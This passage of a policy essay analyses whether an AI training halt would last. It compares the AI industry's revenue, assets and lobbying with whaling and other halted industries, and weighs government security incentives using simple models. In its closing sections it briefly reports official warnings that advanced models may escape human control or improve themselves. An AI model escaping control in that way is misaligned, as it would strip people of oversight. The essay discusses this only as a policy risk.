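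A cap on computing power falls in between. Suppose the rival would need four times the permitted amount to match the leader. Barnett cited an estimate that, in image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that rate, the rival could match the leader without exceeding the cap after about 18 months. The leader would then have much less reason to defend the cap. Language models may improve at a different speed, and a halt that also restricted research would slow the rival.

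The companies have discussed limits that resemble the first kind. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. OpenAI suggested measuring a model by how well it predicts text.

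Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on that measure and offered to work together. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected it to push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

The exchange shows that the choice of measure matters commercially, because a limit on text prediction would constrain some training methods more than others. It does not reveal either company's motives. Kaplan's objections could come from someone who wanted effective limits or from a company that expected to lose from this particular measure.

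Neither company was proposing an indefinite halt. Under OpenAI's plan, a company with good safeguards could continue, so it might defend the plan against less careful rivals while pressing for permission to pass the next limit. The organic food sector won something similar in Europe, a rule it could accept rather than a general ban.

Many people inside the AI companies want the option of slowing down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the American government to help build the tools for it. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder, their statement does not call for a pause, and it describes pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Support that depends on others slowing down too could disappear quickly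 if a rival seemed to be cheating.

The industry is also divided. Some of its leaders think safety comes from containing powerful AI and others from spreading it widely, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A company whose strategy depends on catching up, or on giving models away, has less to gain from a halt. Better evidence of the leaders' intentions would be whether they support a limit that binds them before their competitors, and whether they still support it once those competitors catch up.

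### Why supporters want defenders that last

Barnett fears that a halt would last too long, while many of its supporters fear that governments would lift it too early. Supporters see lifting it too early as the worse mistake, because someone could then build a system that nobody can control, and that may be impossible to undo. A halt that lasts a year too long would deprive people of a year of benefits, including medical advances that might have saved lives, but governments could still lift it.

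On this view, a halt needs defenders who remain after the initial alarm fades. Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause, expected countries outside the agreement to catch up, creating political pressure to end the pause. Someone who favours one can accept that prediction and conclude that a halt needs organised supporters from the start.

Someone would also need to argue over whether the conditions that supporters propose for ending a halt had been met. The Senate bill quotes a call from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". No test can establish when either condition has been met. Companies would say that they had met them long before many scientists agreed, and governments would hear mostly from the companies unless someone else was paid to follow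 the evidence.

Groups that defend a halt for a long time could still be poor judges of when to end it. A residents' group might keep opposing data centres after researchers had solved the safety problem, or drop its opposition in exchange for cheaper electricity before they had. A verification body that counts chips could tell governments whether anyone was cheating, but not whether the next system was safe to train. Evaluators are better placed to judge that, although they would need funding that did not depend on their findings.

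Some campaigners would rather stop AI first and decide later when to resume. This makes a coalition easier to build, because people who disagree about what AI should eventually do can still agree to stop it. It also postpones the argument about when to resume until the halt has its own staff, beneficiaries and opponents, who may want different things from a restart.

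## Would a halted AI industry lose its strength?

A halt that covered only the training of more powerful models would probably leave the AI industry strong for a long time. Companies could keep selling the models they already have, and they would have other uses for most of their chips and engineers. A ban that also stopped people from using advanced AI would weaken the industry faster, but governments would find it harder to adopt because it would anger businesses that had come to rely on AI.

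### Whaling and AI in the same money

The world's permitted whale catch in 1982 would have brought in about $120 million, or roughly $360 million at today's prices, if each whale had been worth as much as a Norwegian one. The IWC's limits for that year allowed about 14,000 whales, and the average whale earned a Norwegian boat about 57,000 kroner in 1987, or about $8,500 at that year's exchange rate.

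Japanese figures suggest this is about right. Kirk reported in *Whalers' fear* in 1980 that Japan's whalers took 5,510 whales and that people ate 11,300 tons of the meat. The New Republic's *Whaling and Lamentation* describes a Japanese supermarket selling whale steak for $1.80 a pound. At that price, the meat would have cost shoppers about $45 million, or some $180 million in today's money. Profits were smaller, and the large company Taiyo Fisheries lost $12 million on whaling in 1978.

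The AI industry is hundreds or thousands of times larger, depending on which part of it one counts:

| Business | Yearly value at 2026 prices | Multiple of whaling |
|---|---|---|
| World whaling, 1982 | $0.36 billion | 1 |
| OpenAI's revenue | $50 billion | 140 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $68 billion | 190 |
| Nvidia's sales | $463 billion | 1,300 |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2,000 |

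(All figures are approximate. Those for Anthropic and Nvidia are four times their latest quarter.)

The OpenAI figure comes from Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), and the figure for the chipmaker Nvidia comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the spending plans of the four big technology companies. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that their total is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier.

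Anthropic also publishes a higher figure, a "run rate" of $81 billion at the end of October. The company calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 months of subscriptions, so one good month can raise the figure a lot (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

Adding up the rows would count some money several times, because Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, Anthropic pays them for computing, and they spend part of their money on chips. But Anthropic alone takes in as much every two days as the world's whalers earned in a year.

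Whaling's small size also helps explain why Japan gave in to American pressure over the moratorium. Under a 1979 American law, a country that undermined the IWC's conservation work would lose half its fishing allocation in US waters. Japanese boats caught about $500 million worth of fish a year there, and half of that was more than five times what Japanese shoppers spent on whale meat. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi, 1989) notes that when the United States imposed this penalty over research whaling in April 1988, Japan had no allocation left to lose, so the penalty was only symbolic.

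It is hard to think of anything another country could threaten to take from the United States or China that either would value more than AI.

### Present revenue and future revenue

A halt on training new models would stop AI companies' growth before it reduced their sales. Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, from models it had already trained. It could keep selling those models during a halt.

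Suppose a company's revenue is 70 a year and would have grown by 30% a year, but a halt keeps it at 70. The company forgoes 21 in the first year, 48 in the second and 84 in the third, which is more than the 70 it still earns.

Its revenue might not stay flat, though. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan, and other businesses could still adopt existing models during a halt. But competitors could catch up if the leaders had to stop improving their models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that cheaper models, many of them Chinese, are already contributing to slower growth. After a few years of a halt, several companies might sell equally good models, and prices would fall.

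At first, however, a halted company might be more profitable. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported. A halt would save OpenAI whatever it now spends on training larger models, and it could use some of that money to lobby.

The stock market gives some idea of how much future revenue is at stake. Anthropic priced its first public share offering at $83 a share, valuing the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. That is about 20 times its yearly revenue. If a permanent halt ended its growth and investors would then pay only five times revenue (a guess), the company would be worth about $340 billion, and its shareholders would lose more than $1 trillion.

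Shares in an AI company would lose most of their value as soon as shareholders believed the halt would last. Anyone who bought shares after the fall would gain if governments lifted the halt, so the company would always have owners with a reason to want repeal. The old whaling companies had fewer such owners, because hardly anyone expected whaling to become a growth industry.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, with $70 billion due before September 2027. The total is about 13 times its yearly revenue, so it evidently expects to grow. If a halt stopped that growth, Anthropic would have to renegotiate its contracts or find other uses for the computing, which would give it an urgent reason to fight the halt during the halt's first year.

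### What the industry would keep

Chips would hold their value well at first, because a processor used to train models can usually run them too. Norwegian whaling boats are similar, since their owners can also use them for fishing. But chips become outdated within several years, so a company that stopped buying them would eventually have very few useful ones left.

Under a training halt, companies would probably keep buying chips to serve their customers. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips but would have good reason to design better ones, because buyers would still want chips that run models more cheaply. The industry could therefore restart with better equipment than it had when it stopped. Germany's nuclear operators, by contrast, were demolishing their reactors within a few years.

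Engineers could stay with their employers and move to permitted work, such as making existing models cheaper to run, building products around them, training smaller models or testing systems for safety. The companies would keep their payrolls and their links to politicians in the places where their staff live. Some of the most ambitious researchers would probably leave, perhaps for countries outside the agreement or for government laboratories.

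A trained model is a computer file, so it doesn't wear out like equipment or retire like a worker. A company can earn money from it for as long as customers want it and there is hardware to run it. The model's knowledge would go out of date, although a narrow halt might allow companies to update it.

Models also store some of the AI industry's expertise, whereas whaling companies depended on experienced harpooners. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, a company could lose many of its researchers during a halt and still have models that can do part of their work.

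A model may not have learned its makers' tacit knowledge, because models learn largely from what people have written. The skill most vulnerable to a halt is probably training at the largest scale. Staff who run a single job on an enormous number of chips learn to deal with hardware failures and unstable training they would rarely see in a small experiment.

A company would forget almost all of this experience in ten years at the rate Benkard estimated for an aircraft maker. The loss would be smaller if the halt allowed large training runs below the limit. Training smaller models could keep AI staff in practice, as making near beer did for brewers. If the rule let staff repeat runs of the size they had already done, they might lose hardly any skill.

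Even a serious loss of skill would matter less to large AI companies than it did to whalers. The first few large training runs after a halt might fail or cost several times as much as they should, but a company earning billions of dollars a month could afford that.

### The data centres that could fail first

Data centres built with borrowed money are the part of the industry most likely to collapse quickly. Suppose a developer spends 100 on a data centre and borrows 80 of it at 8% interest. It receives 12 a year in rent and spends 3 on running costs, which leaves 9 to cover interest of 6.4. If a halt reduces demand and the rent falls by a quarter, only 6 is left, and the developer can't pay its lenders the full 6.4.

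Before any halt, investors already feared that rising interest rates would make debt unaffordable for several developers, the Milwaukee Sun reports. Developers' customers can sometimes leave quickly, too. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If Anthropic gave notice, it would owe about $3.75 billion more on a contract worth up to $45 billion, and SpaceX would have to find another customer.

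A bankruptcy would remove the developer but leave the building and its chips. If a new owner bought the data centre in the example for 40, the remaining income of 6 a year would be a 15% return. The new owner would also profit if the halt ended and rents rose again, so it would have a reason to oppose the halt and, unlike the bankrupt developer, could have the money to do so.

Large companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would be the most likely buyers because they have other businesses to support them. A halt might therefore concentrate the industry in fewer companies, as Prohibition did with brewing, and make it easier to organise.

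### A narrow halt and a broad ban

A ban on running advanced models would change most of these conclusions:

| Asset | Narrow halt on training | Broad ban on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Present revenue | Continues, perhaps at lower prices | Mostly stops |
| Chips | Run existing models | Lose much of their value |
| Engineers | Move to permitted work | Many leave the industry |
| Trained models | Keep earning | Sit in storage or are destroyed |
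| Skill in the largest training runs | Fades, depending on the limit | Fades faster |
| Indebted data centres | Some fail | Most fail |

New Zealand's exploration ban resembled a narrow halt, because producers kept operating, while Germany's nuclear phase-out was closer to a broad ban.

A narrow AI halt would leave its opponents rich, which makes repeal more likely, but a broad ban would be harder to adopt because it would turn thousands of business customers into opponents, including hospitals and banks with no interest in training a model. A broad ban would also stop uses of AI that few people think are dangerous.

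A government could start with a narrow halt and broaden it later. But AI companies would expect this and fight the narrow halt as if it were the broad one.

### How long would the industry stay ahead?

In the earlier invented example, defenders who started at 60 and grew by 5% a year took about 2.4 years to overtake an industry that started at 100 and shrank by 15% a year. To represent AI, suppose the industry would pay 10,000 and everything else stays the same:

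ln(10,000/60) ÷ ln(1.05/0.85) ≈ 24 years

An industry with 100 times as much at stake stays ahead only ten times as long. But if its stake does not shrink at all, the crossing takes about 105 years:

ln(10,000/60) ÷ ln(1.05) ≈ 105 years

The table shows the number of years before the same defenders overtake industries of different sizes:

| Yearly change in the industry's stake | Starting at 100 | Starting at 1,000 | Starting at 10,000 |
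|---|---|---|---|
| −15% | 2.4 | 13.3 | 24.2 |
| −5% | 5.1 | 28.1 | 51.1 |
| 0% | 10.5 | 57.7 | 104.9 |
| +5% or more | Never | Never | Never |

The rates at which the two stakes change matter more than the industry's starting stake, because the ratio of the industry's stake to the defenders' falls by the same percentage every year. At the original rates, making the industry's stake ten times larger delays the point where the defenders overtake it by about 11 years, however large it was before. If the industry's stake stopped shrinking, the defenders would take more than four times as long to overtake it, and if it grew as fast as theirs, they never would.

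The AI industry could grow stronger during a halt, because a compute overhang might make the first training run afterward far more valuable than any before it. Whaling companies instead weakened, because the price of whale meat stagnated while their costs rose.

The numbers are illustrative, including the 10,000 for AI companies' spending, which matters only as a ratio to the defenders' figure. If fear of AI raised the defenders' figure to 6,000, the lines would again cross after 2.4 years. A voting rule or a treaty could also protect a halt for much of the time the industry was ahead. But the example suggests that waiting for the AI industry to weaken would be a poor plan for keeping a narrow halt.

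### What AI money bought in 2026

The 2026 US elections showed that AI money does not easily win over voters. AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Some of the money came from people who wanted stronger rules. The Leading the Future network favours light regulation and a single national law that would override state ones. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. (Anthropic has given millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it goes to elections.)

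The two networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million to oppose Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks became more cautious. Shortly before election day, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million, their largest sum in such a race, on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

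On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the Democrats win Congress. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Reports often combine AI with cryptocurrency, which makes the AI industry's election losses look larger. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next day. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed that crypto groups accounted for about $170 million of the $250 million. Republicans also did badly that night, so some of the candidates would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements.

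Even so, the election is weak evidence about how hard the industry would fight a halt. The $79 million equals about ten hours of Anthropic's revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic each spent 1% of their yearly revenue on politics, the total would be about $1.2 billion a year, or 15 times as much. They might spend that much to prevent a halt that could cost their shareholders a trillion dollars.

They could also shift their spending from advertisements to lobbying. Advertisements have to persuade voters, who mostly dislike data centres, while lobbyists need to persuade only a few officials, often in private and on technical points such as where to set a limit. White argues that much of the crypto groups' influence came from lawmakers' fear of them, which their defeat has now reduced. The AI networks may have the same problem. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and had just over $20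 million left, though its donors could quickly give more.

### Why governments might want the industry back

A government that wanted more powerful AI for its own security could keep even an unpopular industry strong. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use AI, and a training halt would limit what they could buy or build.

American officials have talked about both winning at AI and managing it. In September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. In October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. A month later, Reuters reported that Trump had told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China.

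China's economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The warning is strong for such an official publication, but it does not commit the government to stop anything.

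Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that rivalry makes a pause unworkable. Amir addresses a limited proposal in which development of the most capable systems would slow at agreed danger levels, and the few countries able to build them would verify the slowdown. Amir argues that even this would require each government to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

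Part of the argument is that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and visible factories. AI needs data, chips and skilled people spread around the world. Amir points out that within a year of the United States restricting exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

That example shows that a rival can get around export controls, but it is weaker evidence that one could hide a large training run. The largest runs need huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity. Data centres as large as those that led to moratoria in rural Georgia would be hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors would have more trouble detecting research on better methods, which can continue on a small scale and reduce the computing that a later run needs.

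A government could also exempt its own defence research from the halt. This could preserve AI skills, much as the exemption for scientific research preserved the skills of Japan's Antarctic whalers. A secret laboratory with a few hundred engineers might retain the ability to train models at the largest scale, which companies would lose. It would also employ officials and contractors who wanted the work to continue.

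Such an arrangement may already be starting to form. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. In a joint statement a few days later, the companies announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings. The agency's request shows how a government might stop open work on a dangerous subject while allowing some research to continue under its supervision.

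Governments can support an industry even when it is unprofitable. *Commercial Whaling Adrift*, by the Earth Island Institute, which campaigns against whaling, puts Japan's yearly whaling subsidies at $37.7 million, twice what the whale meat sells for. A state that thought its security depended on AI would presumably pay much more to support its AI industry.

### Why they might keep the halt anyway

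Governments that fear losing control of AI could have a security reason to keep a halt, because a country gains nothing from being first to build a system it can't control. On 30 November 2026 the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to agree that humans must always control AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction.

An invented example shows how strong the fear has to be. Suppose a government values being the only one with a new system at 100, and values losing control of it at −1,000. It thinks the chance of losing control is *p*. If its rival has stopped, building the system is worth:

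(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 1,000

If *p* is 5%, this comes to 45, so the government builds. If *p* is 20%, it comes to −120, so the government keeps the halt out of self-interest. The two choices are equally good for the government when *p* is about 9%.

Amir's objection is much weaker when both governments think the danger is above that level. Amir prefers restraints that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as requiring a human decision before any use of lethal force. For a frightened government, a halt would come close to being such a restraint, as long as it believed its rival had stopped.

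If one side came to believe that its rival was building the technology anyway, it would expect the danger to exist whether or not it joined in, and holding back would only leave the gains to the rival. Inspection therefore matters even when both sides fear the technology, because it lets them act on that fear without worrying that the other is still building.

The American halt on nuclear tests has lasted partly because it protects a lead, and the United States might see an AI halt the same way. China would have less reason to accept a halt that kept it in second place. A limit that let China catch up would suit it better, but American officials would be more likely to object.

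Shared fear might also fade. If a halt works, nobody sees the disaster it prevents, and new leaders may put *p*, the chance of disaster, at 5% where their predecessors put it at 20%. Better safety research could justify a lower figure, and lifting the halt might then be sensible. But a government could also lower its estimate because its generals wanted the system, or because the companies that hoped to build the system had spent ten years arguing that it was safe.
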